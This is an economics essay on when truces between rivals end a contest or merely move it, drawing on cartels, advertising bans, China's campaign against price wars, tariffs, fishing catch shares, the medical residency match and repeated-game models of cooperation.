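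The size of the loss depends on the assumptions. In this model the firms share sales according to capacity, so adding capacity wins a firm a larger share. Steen and Sørgard describe a model by Osborne and Pitchik that has no such rule, but firms still build spare capacity so they can threaten to flood the market when they bargain over shares. Fershtman and Gandal also studied firms that compete in research to cut costs. A price agreement made those firms do more research, but it lowered their profits only when research was cheap. Brod and Shivakumar extended that model and found that firms with differing products gain from a price agreement if enough of each firm's discoveries leak to the other. Buyers can gain as well. In simulations by Fershtman and Pakes, price agreements led to better products, and the improvement was worth more to buyers than the higher prices cost them.

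The order of the decisions matters too. Fershtman and Gandal pointed out that firms can't lose by agreeing on the earlier decision, such as investment, and then competing on price, because they could always agree to invest what they would have invested anyway. A truce is therefore safer for the rivals when it covers the slow, costly decision, which Fershtman and Muller thought was the hardest to agree on.

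### Coal, cement and airlines

German coal producers formed a legal cartel in 1919 and fixed their total output. Experts periodically assessed each member's capacity, and the cartel set the member's quota as a percentage of it. Capacity also determined how many votes a member had. Producers therefore expanded to win bigger quotas. Steen and Sørgard quote a 1932 account by Bloch, who put the industry's eventual capacity at about 25 percent above its highest output in the boom. Bloch saw the same pattern in German iron. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of the quotas, because over-optimistic producers also build too much in booms without a cartel.

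The evidence on Norwegian cement is stronger. From the 1920s, three producers sold through a joint office and divided the home market according to capacity. They exported the rest of their cement at a price that usually covered the cost of running a plant but not of building one. In a 1999 study, Steen and Sørgard tested whether the producers were also coordinating capacity by looking at how exports changed as the home market grew. Exports would fall if the producers were coordinating, because they would sell at home what they had been exporting, but would rise if they were racing to build more capacity than the home market needed. Steen and Sørgard found signs of a race in 1956–1967 but none before the Second World War, when the home market was small.

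Röller and Steen later estimated that by the end of the cartel, Norway as a whole was worse off than if the three firms had competed with no agreement. After the firms merged into a monopoly in 1968, Norwegian buyers lost from higher prices, but by the same estimates the country saved more than that by ending the loss-making exports. As in the worked example, a complete truce wasted less than a partial one but left buyers worse off.

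This doesn't establish that the producers themselves would have earned more by competing, which is what Fershtman and Gandal's result predicts. There is little direct evidence for that. Asch and Seneca found in 1976 that cartels tended to be unprofitable, but other researchers have found the opposite. Günster and colleagues studied firms that the European Commission fined for price fixing between 1983 and 2004. Both profits and research spending rose in the cartel years, so the firms seem to have put some of the extra money into competing through research while still earning more.

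Broader agreements appear to do better for their members. Dick examined twelve Japanese export industries with price cartels. Four performed well, and three of those four limited capacity as well as price. Deltas and colleagues found that the more tightly organized shipping cartels serving America just before the First World War also did better. But breadth may not explain all of the difference, because rivals who trust each other enough to sign a broad agreement may be better at keeping any agreement.

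British refrigerator makers spent a smaller share of revenue on advertising after their truce on price ended. In 1958, when they still had an agreement not to compete on price, they spent 3.5 to 4 percent of sales revenue on advertising. Ten years later, when they were competing on price, they spent 1.1 percent.

In American aviation, the government imposed the truce. Until deregulation in 1978, a federal board set fares on routes between states, and airlines competed by offering more flights and better service. Passengers benefited, but those who would have preferred a cheaper seat could rarely buy one. Borenstein and Netz tested whether fixed fares also led airlines to schedule departures close together, since an airline that can't undercut a rival can take some of its customers by scheduling flights close to the rival's. They compared 1975 with 1986 and found no clear difference, partly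 because regulators had also influenced the number of flights.

The pattern is clearer in Norway, where two airlines apparently coordinated the price of flexible tickets after deregulation in 1994. On routes they both served, they moved their departures closer together, and on the biggest of those routes they added more seats than they would have under full competition. Passengers paid the coordinated fare and had fewer departure times to choose from.

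### Closing the advertising arena

The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. Companies could still compete on price, and the banned ads had mostly moved smokers between brands, so according to the theory the companies should have gained or at least not lost.

*The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) reports that cigarette companies shifted some of their spending from broadcasting to print. It finds that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban, but had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after it. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, also concluded that the ban made the companies compete less, and Steen and Sørgard cite Eckard's paper as evidence that profits rose. Roberts and Samuelson found that the companies' advertising from 1971 to 1982 fitted a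 model in which they chose it to maximize their joint profits. The companies apparently did not start an equally wasteful race in magazines and newspapers.

The size of the gain is uncertain, and studies of tobacco share prices disagree about whether investors expected one. Broadcasters had also carried anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette commercials. The end of the commercials removed the reason for those messages, and losing them may by itself have helped sales.

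Companies and smokers had different interests in the ban. Weaker competition tends to raise prices, which costs smokers money but may also lead some to smoke less. Saffer and Chaloupka, in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimate that comprehensive bans can cut tobacco use by 6.3 percent. They expected the outdoor advertising ban in the later settlement between American states and the industry to have little effect on advertising spending or smoking, because companies could still use other media.

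### China's campaign against involution

Chinese officials use "involution", or *neijuan*, to mean competition so intense that it brings diminishing returns, as GDN Online's *China to probe food delivery platforms* explains. In 2025 and 2026 they tried to restrain it in many industries at once, aiming more to redirect rivalry than to end it. The state news site 中国网 reports in *如何整治“内卷式”竞争？* (2026) that a deputy head of the market regulator promised at a press conference to move firms from competing on price to competing on quality. The regulator had handled 29,000 cases of shoddy, underpriced goods by the end of August 2026.

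For about a year from the spring of 2025, Meituan, Alibaba and JD.com competed for food-delivery orders with huge discounts. City News Service's *Food-Delivery Price War That Served Up One-Yuan Coffee Faces New Curbs* describes lattes for one yuan, about 15 US cents. 王 (2026), in *外卖大战一年账单*, puts the three companies' combined cost at 150 billion yuan or more, about $22 billion. At the peak, the discounts more than doubled daily orders.

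The regulator summoned the companies in 2025, and they promised to standardize their subsidies (Caixin Global, *China’s Regulator Ramps Up Push to Curb Food Delivery Subsidy War*, 2025). The warnings had no effect (Trivium China, *Beijing pressures platforms to end the food delivery price war*, 2026). A higher-level competition body opened an investigation in January 2026. In June the regulator published draft rules that would stop platforms from forcing restaurants to join subsidy campaigns or pay for them (AsiaOne, *China issues draft rules on food delivery subsidy*, 2026).

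Spending then fell sharply. Meituan made a profit of 2.07 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, after losing 18.6 billion a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *美团Q3营收1155.56亿超预期，经调整净利18.5亿扭亏* (2026). Almost all of that swing came from the division that includes food delivery. If Meituan had moved its whole subsidy budget into competing for the same customers in another way, its profit could not have recovered this much.

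Some rivalry took other forms. Feng (2026), in *Dishing the dirt*, reports allegations in official media that Meituan paid merchants to expose a rival's practices and faced similar complaints itself. Alibaba put more money into AI, but that is largely a separate contest, which it had reasons to enter whatever happened in food delivery. It is unclear how much of the improvement the government caused. Subsidies were already falling in the first quarter of 2026, before the draft rules appeared, and by then market shares had stopped moving much. The companies may simply have learned that further discounts would win them little.

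Much of the subsidy money went to customers as cheap meals, so it wasn't wasted. The waste was in orders that cost more to make and deliver than they were worth to the buyer. When subsidies end, the platforms stop paying for those orders, but they also keep money that their customers used to get. Restaurants that had to help pay for the discounts gain too.

In February 2026 the regulator issued guidelines against misleading car prices and selling cars below cost, while allowing normal promotions. The car columnist 洗车日 says in *监管都出手喊反内卷了，为啥汽车价格战还在升级？* (2026) that open cuts in list prices became less common afterwards. Dealers instead offered interest-free loans with smaller down payments, trade-in subsidies and temporary perks. In one example, reported in Yicai Global's *Tesla Joins September Discount Rush in China With up to USD1,940 Subsidy* (2026), buyers could get a cash reward and help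 with their insurance.

A cheap loan lowers what the buyer pays just as a price cut does, so carmakers had switched to a different kind of discount and the price war continued. Buyers kept most of the benefit. Carmakers had little left to give up, since *Rising raw material costs hit Chinese carmakers' profit margins, price war plans* (Ren, 2026) reports that by July they were earning about 1,500 yuan on a 100,000-yuan car. Falling demand would have made discounts tempting in any case. Gasgoo's *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes* (2026) reports that sales up to mid-October were 22 percent lower than a year earlier and that no company dared to be the first to stop cutting prices.

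Regulators did try to act early in one new arena. In September they warned carmakers not to start price wars abroad (Ruberry, 2026, *Beijing warns automakers against overseas price wars*). Such a truce would hurt foreign buyers if it worked, though foreign carmakers would welcome it.

Makers of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, had built far too many plants. The six largest drew up a $7 billion plan to cut capacity and coordinate prices. China's competition regulator stopped the plan in January 2026, according to pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026). Futures prices fell by about 12 percent in two trading days, judging from the figures in OPIS's *China Solar Faces Regulatory Reset With Halt to Coordinated Controls*. Traders had evidently expected the plan to make panel makers pay more.

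Trivium China (2026) called the decision an enormous setback for the industry's best chance of shrinking to a sensible size. After the regulator blocked the truce on capacity, eight producers signed a narrower one on price in August. MLex's *Chinese polysilicon giants pledge not to sell below cost in industry initiative* (2026) describes it as a pledge not to sell below cost, with an industry method for calculating that cost.

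That resembles the arrangement that made both of Fershtman and Gandal's firms poorer, but nobody has announced a rule that gives bigger plants a bigger share of sales, and a producer with idle plants has little reason to build more. The more likely problem is that a price floor keeps surplus plants open longer. Sorensen notes in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* that China is on course to make five to eight times as many panels as it is expected to need at home, and argues that the campaign manages this imbalance without correcting it.

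How a price floor affects buyers depends on how officials calculate cost. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) reports that, under a September notice on those products, the calculation should normally use each firm's own cost, and the industry average only when that is unavailable. If the floor is based on its own cost, a producer that finds a cheaper process may still lower its price, so rivals can compete by cutting costs and buyers can share the savings. A floor based on the average would stop the most efficient producers from passing on all their savings, and buyers would pay more to keep less efficient ones in business.

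## When have limits in markets ended a contest instead of moving it?

The Chinese polysilicon producers' pledge restricts only one way of winning orders. Other rules decide who gets the prize, or how much of it each rival gets, so that extra effort brings nothing more. If truces fail because rivals shift their effort to other ways of competing, rules that allot the prize should fail less often than rules that restrict how rivals compete for it. Trade, fishing and the hiring of young doctors offer a test. Restrictions came first in all three, and in fishing and medicine a new way of allotting the prize replaced them.

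### Tariffs and the barriers that replace them

A tariff is a tax on imports. It moves sales from foreign firms to domestic ones, but when trading partners respond with their own tariffs, every country loses exports and pays more for what it buys. Since 1947 governments have negotiated limits on tariffs in several rounds of talks, at first under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). But a government can also protect an industry by setting import quotas, charging extra duties on goods it judges unfairly cheap, or writing product standards that favor local firms. In his 1988 book *Protectionism*, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati named this the law of constant protection, which says that when governments reduce one kind of protection, another kind grows to replace it. Read literally, the law is the strong form of the displacement argument applied to trade.

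Copeland (1990), in *Strategic Interaction among Nations*, modelled the problem as a two-stage game. Two governments first make a binding agreement on a negotiable barrier, such as a tariff. Each then chooses, in its own interest, a barrier that the agreement can't cover. Both know during the talks that the second stage is coming. Copeland found that the agreement pushes governments towards less efficient forms of protection, as Bhagwati's law predicts. The countries still gain from it, provided that the negotiable barrier was in use before the talks and the two barriers are not perfect substitutes.

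A small example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose each government can protect an industry with a tariff, red tape at the border, or both. A government gains 10P − P²/2 from P units of protection, which is highest at 10 units, and each unit costs the other country 10. Red tape protects as well as a tariff does, but R units of it also waste wR²/2, where w measures how wasteful red tape is.

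Without an agreement, each government sets a tariff of 10 and uses no red tape. It gains 50 from its own protection and loses 100 from the other's, so each country is 50 worse off than under free trade. If they abolish tariffs, each government adds red tape until one more unit would waste as much as it gains, which happens at R = 10/(1 + w).

| Clumsiness of red tape (w) | Red tape after the tariff ban | Displacement | Each country's loss |
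|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 20% | 10 |

In the top row, red tape is a perfect substitute, so the ban achieves nothing. In the other rows, red tape is less efficient and governments use less of it. Both countries are better off, although some of the remaining protection is now more wasteful. The inefficiency of red tape keeps displacement below 100 percent in this model, though critics often complain that trade deals drive protection into its least efficient forms.

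Like the contest models, this one leaves out newly invented barriers. It also assumes that governments keep the tariff agreement. The steep tariffs the United States imposed in 2025 violated that assumption and had little to do with displacement.

To measure substitution, researchers have to separate it from barriers that would have appeared anyway, such as food safety rules that citizens wanted. Nuno Limão and Patricia Tovar, in *Policy Choice* (2011), did so by comparing products within Turkey, which had committed to different limits on different tariffs. Where a commitment constrained tariffs more, Turkey was more likely to use other barriers and made them stricter, but the increase did not cancel the tariff cuts. Chad Bown and Tovar also found substitution in India, where the products with the largest tariff cuts in the reform of the early 1990s became more likely to face antidumping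 duties and emergency import restrictions. Both studies support the weak form, and the Turkish one counts directly against the strong form.

The growth of trade is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to the economist Krueger, the GATT rounds were the main means of freeing trade after the war, and between 1950 and 1970 world output grew by 5.2 percent a year while exports grew by 7.3 percent. At those rates, output nearly tripled in twenty years and exports quadrupled. Exports probably wouldn't have grown so much faster than output if governments had replaced each tariff with an equally strong barrier. Recovery from the war and cheaper transport also helped, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from the agreements. Bhagwati evidently didn't take the law literally either, since Bhagwati, Krishna and Rivera-Batiz (2020) credit the same negotiations with spurring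 sustained growth in trade.

### The race to fish

Nobody owns a fish in the open sea until somebody catches it. To protect the stock, a regulator can set a total catch for the year and close the season when the fleet reaches it. This may save the fish, but a boat owner who waits will miss the season. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith explain in *Slowing the race to fish* that a cap on the whole fleet's catch does not remove the incentive to race and can even strengthen it. Owners buy larger boats, stronger engines and more gear than the catch requires. They land so many fish at once that most are frozen, and crews take risks in bad weather.

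Regulators have often tried to slow the race to catch fish by limiting boats or gear, and owners have put their money into whatever the rules left open. In the salmon fishery of Bristol Bay, Alaska, no boat may be longer than 32 feet, so owners have built wider, deeper boats with more powerful engines. *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes* describes how increasing regulation in the Gulf of Mexico left the red snapper fleet with very short seasons, a continuing race, and large numbers of fish thrown back because they were under the legal size.

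Suppose ten identical boats compete for a catch worth $10 million, and each boat's share of the catch equals its share of the fleet's total fishing power. Under the contest formula from the earlier sections, with r = 1, each owner does best by spending $900,000, which leaves a profit of only $100,000. If the regulator limits nets but engines add as much fishing power per dollar, the owners buy engines instead, and their spending and profit stay the same.

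Under catch shares, the regulator still sets a total catch but divides it beforehand among boats, people or groups. Someone with 1 percent of the quota for golden tilefish in the Gulf of Mexico may land 1 percent of that year's total at any time, or lease the right to another boat. In the example, each of the ten owners now has the right to catch $1 million worth of fish. A faster boat doesn't increase that amount, so the quota has reduced r in the formula to zero. Owners now have reason to spend only on catching their fish cheaply or selling them well. If the cheapest way of landing the share costs $300,000, each owner clears $700,000.

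Halibut is the best-known case. By the early 1990s, regulators opened the main halibut grounds off Alaska for only two or three 24-hour periods a year. Individual quotas began there in 1995, and the season has since lasted about eight months. British Columbia had adopted quotas four years earlier, which makes Alaska a useful comparison for the years in between. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, reviews studies which found that the share of halibut Canadian wholesalers sold fresh rose from 42 percent to 94 percent. The premium they earned over Alaskan halibut, which was still mostly frozen, rose from 15 percent to 70 percent.

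One famous fishery could be an exception, so Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith studied 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares. In their 2017 study in *Nature*, they paired each with a similar fishery that had not adopted them at the same time, and compared how the spread of landings over the year changed in the two. Birkenbach reports in *Research highlight* that fisheries with catch shares took about one extra month, on average, to bring in 80 percent of their catch.

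If boats that gave up racing in one fishery had joined the race in its partner, the race would have been displaced and the pairing would have failed as a comparison. It would have exaggerated the benefit of quotas, because the comparison fishery would have sped up while the other slowed down. Birkenbach and colleagues argue in the later paper that distance and limits on entry kept most boats from switching. If so, the limits on entry helped prevent displacement, and quotas might do less in a region where boats can fish wherever they like.

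A month is much less than the halibut story suggests, and less than the gain in the Environmental Defense Fund's *North Americas Net Gains*, where the average season in 15 fisheries grew from 63 days the year before catch shares to 245 days five years after. The Fund campaigns for catch shares, and the fisheries in its sample had been in trouble. The measures also differ, because season length is the time the law allows for fishing, and a fleet can still land most of its fish in a small part of that time. In some of *Nature*'s 39 fisheries, earlier rules had already spread out the season, so there was little racing left to stop.

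In a few fisheries, the catch became concentrated in a shorter part of the year after the change. These were mostly fisheries for cheaper species, caught by boats that also caught more valuable ones. Crews apparently hurried through the cheaper fish to leave more time for the valuable ones. They were scheduling their own year and did not threaten anyone else's share, although the pattern looks like a race when a single species is viewed alone.

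Evidence on prices is less favourable. If catch shares end the gluts, fish should sell for more, but Birkenbach and colleagues compared prices in the 39 fisheries for three years before and after the change and found mixed results. Species with a good market for fresh fish tended to rise in price, while others fell. An owner with a secure share may still fish when the stock gathers to spawn, as many others do, because the lower cost of catching the fish makes up for the lower price. Neither paper measured how much owners spent on boats and gear, which is the waste that matters most here, so the evidence that catch shares reduced it is indirect. The 39 fisheries also leave out some of the biggest, including Alaskan pollock, for which only annual figures were available.

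### Young doctors and the failure of deadlines

American medical graduates train in hospitals before they practise independently. At the start of the twentieth century, hospitals began to compete for the best students by hiring a little earlier than their rivals. Roth and Xing (1994) report in *Jumping the Gun* that by 1944 students were arranging their hospital posts two years before graduation. At that stage, hospitals knew little about how good the students would be, and students knew little about which branch of medicine they wanted.

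In 1945 the medical schools and hospitals introduced a common date for offers, and the schools enforced it by refusing to release information about students before then. The rule worked, and hiring moved back to the final year. Competition then shifted to how long an offer stayed open. Hospitals wanted quick answers, because if a first choice took a week to refuse, the second choice would have gone elsewhere. Students wanted to wait in case a better offer came. Hospitals had to keep offers open for ten days in 1945, but by 1949 they rejected even twelve hours as too long. Some students accepted a post in a hurry and broke their word when a better one came.

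In 1990, many federal judges agreed to make no offers to law clerks before noon on 1 May. Patricia Wald, one of the judges, wrote that almost all the hiring in the District of Columbia was over by 12:15. Some judges had made offers before noon. In a later survey, 52 of the 65 judges who answered the question said that some applicants they had wanted to interview already had jobs before the agreed time.

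Hospitals solved their problem in 1952 with a voluntary central match. Students and hospitals still meet and interview as they please, but nobody makes a binding offer. Students submit a ranked list of hospitals, and hospitals submit a ranked list of students. The original procedure gave the same result as the following steps.

1. Each hospital makes provisional offers to the students at the top of its list, one for each post.
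2. Each student keeps the best offer and refuses the others.
3. Hospitals that received refusals make offers to the next students on their lists, and students may drop an offer they hold for a better one.
4. When no hospital has another offer to make, the offers that students hold become final.

A clerk or a computer can process thousands of refusals without anyone waiting by a telephone, so acting fast no longer gives anyone an advantage. The result is also stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to what the match gave them. Such a pair could gain from a private deal, and the match would start to break down.

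Britain provides something close to an experiment. By the mid-1960s British hospitals were hiring students more than a year before graduation, and a royal commission recommended a match on the American model. Nobody realized that the details mattered, so each region designed its own. The regions that used stable procedures, including Edinburgh and Cardiff, stopped the early hiring. The procedures in Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield often produced unstable results, and students and hospitals there soon went back to private deals. Before these regions abandoned their matches, students and hospitals had settled as many as 80 percent of posts in advance, each submitting a list with only one name.

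Two unstable procedures did survive, at Cambridge and at the London Hospital. Each handled only about a hundred posts among people who dealt with one another every year, and Roth and Xing suggest that these relationships may have discouraged cheating.

Alex Kozinski, another federal judge, opposed a match for law clerks because an early offer is one of the few advantages a little-known judge has over a famous one. Reforms that take away the early offer favor the judges with the most prestige. A weaker rival can therefore lose from an agreement that saves everyone time, and the little-known judges had no reason to keep to one.

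### Too many applications

The match took over only the last step of hiring. Hospitals rarely rank a student they haven't interviewed, so students still compete for interviews. Roth and Xing saw signs of this in the 1990s, when students in some specialties spent weeks working at a hospital, hoping to impress it before the match.

Once students could apply online, they could also compete by applying almost everywhere. As with scientists' grant applications, each extra application helps one student only at the expense of others, and it gives hospitals more to read. MedSchoolCoach's *How Many Residency Programs to Apply To (2024)*, using official figures, reports that students in paediatrics sent an average of 26 applications in 2015 and more than 40 in later years. In anaesthesiology, the average rose from 32 to as many as 60.

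In *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, Roth (2026) describes this as a new kind of congestion, in applying and interviewing, after the match had dealt with congestion in offers. The figures support this description, though it might seem self-serving because Roth helped design the procedure the match has used since 1998. An Arizona doctor who is suing the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the main application service, alleges that it collects about $120 million a year from 64,000 applicants, or more than $1,800 each. The fees are partly a transfer from students to the association. The clearer waste is the time students spend applying to hospitals they have little interest in and the time hospitals spend reading those applications.

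Doctors who wanted to stop the growth in applications considered several restrictions, including a cap. Otolaryngology, the ear, nose and throat specialty, chose a different method for the 2021 season. Its applicants had sent an average of 54 applications each in 2020. *Five Is Not Enough* (White, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports that the specialty let each applicant mark a limited number of applications with a signal of real interest. A hospital learns almost nothing from an application about whether the student would come, because applying costs little, but it learns more from a signal, because a student who uses one on a hospital can't use it on another. Most specialties have since copied the idea, and several now give out a few gold signals and a larger number of silver ones.

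Hospitals look closely at signals. AAMC's *Exploring the Relationship Between Signaling, Geographic Preferences, & Interview Invitations* (2026) gives the share of applicants that a typical training programme invited to interview. The next table shows this share for applicants who had said they wanted to live in the programme's region.

| Specialty | Invited with a signal (gold, where there are two levels) | Invited without a signal |
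|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiology | 59% | 1% |
| Dermatology | 50% | 0% |
| Diagnostic radiology | 62% | 4% |
| Internal medicine | 45% | 5% |
| Family medicine | 50% | 27% |
| Paediatrics | 63% | 33% |

Some of the gap arises because applicants signal the places where they are most likely to succeed, and the AAMC did not adjust for their grades or experience. Even so, ten unsignalled applications will bring hardly any interviews in anaesthesiology and two or three in family medicine. In many specialties, signals have made an extra application nearly worthless, though applicants may still send one. APCCMPD's *ERAS Signaling Recommendations* (2026), written for training programmes in lung medicine and critical care, calls a generous supply of signals a "soft cap" on applications, but warns that each signal carries less weight when there are many.

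Residency applications have fallen. Fritz reported in *Update from Leadership* at the start of the 2026 season that the total was nearly 7 percent lower than a year earlier. According to Murphy, in *Here's how many residency programs medical students really apply to*, volumes were the lowest in at least five years, with 2026 averages of 53.7 applications for graduates of American MD schools, 68.2 for graduates of osteopathic schools and 114.3 for graduates of foreign schools. In diagnostic radiology the average was 59, about 20 percent below its 2023 peak, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors.

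Family medicine has the clearest yearly figures. White and colleagues report an average of 56.1 applications in 2022, 53.1 in 2023, 45.5 in 2024, 40.6 in 2025 and 41.0 in 2026. The specialty introduced signals in 2024, so the decline began slightly before them, and it has now stopped. White and colleagues think five signals are too few and propose 10 to 15, at two levels.

Signals may not have caused the whole decline. Murphy mentions better data about hospitals and new tools that help students choose. Between 2023 and 2026, application numbers fell by about a fifth in radiology and slightly more in family medicine. If students were responding only to the value of an unsignalled application, numbers should have fallen much further in radiology, where such an application is worth very little, than in family medicine, where it often leads to an interview. Radiology applicants still send dozens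 of applications that will almost certainly fail, perhaps because a year without a post would cost them far more than the fees.

The drop in applications has not visibly led to another form of applying, but students also compete in other ways. In 2022 the organizations that run the national licensing exam stopped giving scores for its first part, partly to relieve the pressure on students, and hospitals turned to scores on the second part. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Charting Outcomes in the Match* (2026), a blog post on that year's results, notes that those scores have since risen and bunched together, so they distinguish less well between applicants. Five of the twenty most competitive specialty matches in the years it covers took place in 2026. This displacement is less wasteful than sending a fiftieth application, because studying for an exam teaches some medicine.

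### Does the way of allotting the prize explain the difference?

Fishing and medicine support the explanation more strongly than a comparison between unrelated markets could, because each shows much the same competitors before and after the rules changed. Fishermen who had worked around limits on boats and gear slowed down once they had shares of the catch. Hospitals that had competed over how long offers stayed open stopped when offers no longer decided who trained where, and most of them still use the match more than seventy years later.

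A new way of allotting the prize isn't enough by itself. The British regions of Birmingham and Newcastle had one, and it failed because people could do better by going around it. The rules that last leave no rival, and no pair of rivals acting together, with much to gain by ignoring them. A stable match has this property by design. Catch shares have it only where inspectors check what boats land, since an owner could otherwise profit by catching more than the quota and hiding the extra fish.

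Trade is an exception. Tariff agreements restrict one tool and leave the prize unchanged, but on the available evidence they have still done a good deal of good, because the other tools are worse. A restriction can therefore succeed without changing the prize when it closes the most effective arena and the remaining ones are clumsy. The contest models gave the same result when returns diminished in the second arena. Restrictions on fishing boats worked less well because a bigger engine was nearly as good as a bigger net.

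The common date of 1945 is another partial exception. This plain restriction delayed hiring by more than a year because the medical schools controlled information that every hospital needed. In 1949, students and hospitals were fighting over shorter and shorter deadlines and the rule seemed to be in trouble, but posts were still going to students in their final year.

Changing the allotment also tends to move the contest to an earlier stage. Before a fishery adopts catch shares, someone has to decide who gets them. If the regulator plans to reward past catches, owners have a reason to fish harder in the years before the change, and if it plans to consult the industry, they have a reason to lobby. This happens once, whereas the race to fish came back every season, so the saving is probably large. It may still be unfair, because the first owners receive a valuable right for free and later ones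 must buy it. Critics also worry that large companies will end up with most of the quota. In medicine, the earlier stage returns every year. AAMC's *2026 Match Highlights and What's Ahead for the 2027 ERAS Season* (2026) reports that 48,050 applicants submitted lists for 44,344 posts in 2026, so at least 3,700 of them could not get one under any procedure. As long as there are too few posts, students will look for ways to improve their chances of getting one.

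The three are also hard to compare because allotment requires an authority that can carry it out. A government can divide a catch in its own waters, and hospitals can agree to fill their posts through a central office, but no authority has comparable control over the world's markets for cars or steel. Catch shares and the match may have succeeded partly because they had such an authority, and a well-designed restriction might have worked with one too.

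Japan's limit on car exports to the United States went less smoothly than the match. In 1981, under pressure from the United States, Japan capped these exports at 1.68 million cars a year and gave each manufacturer a quota. Since the manufacturers could not export more cars, they sent larger, better-equipped ones that earned more apiece. They also built factories in America, because the limit did not cover cars made there.

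## Can an agreement last when new contests keep appearing?

Japan's carmakers found a way around a limit that still mattered. A truce can also lose its value because the thing it limits stops mattering. A limit on sailing warships, for example, would have lost its value once navies had steam. Rivals who expect such a change have less reason to keep the truce in the meantime. Economists calculate how much less by modeling the truce as a prisoners' dilemma that the same players face repeatedly.

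### How long the future has to last

Suppose A and B play the game from the first section once a year. Each earns 3 in a year when both hold back and 1 in a year when both compete. If only one competes, that one earns 5 that year. Both follow the rule of holding back until the other competes, and then competing every year after that.

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent it is about 0.95. A rival who keeps the truce earns 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A rival who breaks it earns 5 now and 1 in every later year. Keeping the truce pays if

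3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Breaking the truce gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every year that follows, so rivals who care enough about those later years will keep it.

Suppose that each year there is a chance q that a new technology makes the arena irrelevant. Next year's payoff then counts only if the arena survives, so the effective discount factor falls from δ to (1 − q)δ. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive the same formula in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* for two firms that keep prices high while an innovator may drive them both out of the market. They conclude that competition authorities can worry less about collusion in innovative industries.

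With δ at 0.95, the truce holds as long as q is no more than 47 percent, so patient rivals could keep a truce even in an arena that lasts only about two years on average. But this assumes that B notices a breach and responds within a year. If A can compete alone for k years before B responds, the truce holds only if ((1 − q)δ)ᵏ is at least 0.5.

| Years before the other side responds | Highest q at which the truce holds | Average life of such an arena |
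|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 2 years |
| 2 | 26% | 4 years |
| 5 | 8% | 12 years |
| 10 | 2% | 56 years |

Rapid change is therefore most dangerous to truces over things that rivals can build in secret or cannot quickly match.

The formula assumes that rivals don't know when the arena will end. If both sides know which year will be the last, neither has a reason to hold back in that year. They then have nothing to lose by competing in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Ivaldi and colleagues find a milder version of this effect in shrinking markets, where firms cheat more readily because they have less future profit to protect. If rivals can foresee that an arena will become irrelevant, their truce may therefore fail well before it does.

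Laboratory experiments reproduce q almost exactly, because researchers decide at random after each round whether to end the game. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. For one set of payoffs, they estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game, depending on how many games those people had played.

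| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People learned to cooperate when the game was likely to continue and to compete when it wasn't. With these payoffs, cooperation is possible in theory whenever the chance of another round is at least one in three, yet at 50 percent about half of the experienced players still competed from the start. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that most people cooperate only when doing so makes sense even if they are unsure what their partner will do. In the example with A and B, if A thinks B is as likely to compete from the start as to follow the rule, A needs a discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The estimates also suggest that experience matters, and governments rarely get to practice by negotiating the same treaty many times.

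### Punishing a breach somewhere else

Rivals usually meet in several arenas, so B can respond to a breach in one by competing in the others. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the rivals have truces in two arenas with the same payoffs. One arena will last, but the other has a 50 percent chance of becoming irrelevant each year, which lowers its effective discount factor to 0.4.

Suppose B punishes each breach only in the arena where it happens. If A breaks the truce in the short-lived arena, it gains 2 now and loses future payoffs worth 1.33 today, so A breaks it. In the lasting arena, A would also gain 2 from a breach but would lose 8, so it keeps that truce. Now suppose B responds to a breach in either arena by competing in both. A would then do best to break both truces or neither. It would gain 4 and lose 9.33 by breaking both, so it keeps both. In the lasting arena, the loss from a breach exceeds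 the gain by 6. That could support truces in nine short-lived arenas of this kind, because the loss in each falls short of the gain by only 0.67.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when contact across several markets helps firms to cooperate. At least one arena must offer more punishment than its own truce needs. If both of the arenas above were short-lived, a rival that broke both truces would gain 4 and lose only 2.67, so linking the truces would achieve nothing. Ivaldi and colleagues give an example in which two firms are alone in one market and face a third firm in another. When the markets are treated separately, cooperation needs a discount factor of 0.5 in the first and 0.67 in the second. If the two firms link the markets, 0.6 is enough for both.

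Rivals can also link an arena to its successor by offering the next truce only to those who kept the last one. A breach is then still penalized after the old arena has gone. If each new truce followed immediately, q would drop out of the formula. In practice there will be a gap, and a longer gap weakens the link.

American airlines provide some evidence that links between markets help rivals cooperate. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* finds that airlines that meet on few routes do not cooperate in setting fares, while those that meet on many routes coordinate almost perfectly. Additional contact makes a difference only when the airlines have little or moderate contact already. This cooperation means higher fares for passengers. Airline fares are also easy to observe, so the result may not apply to rivals who can hide what they do.

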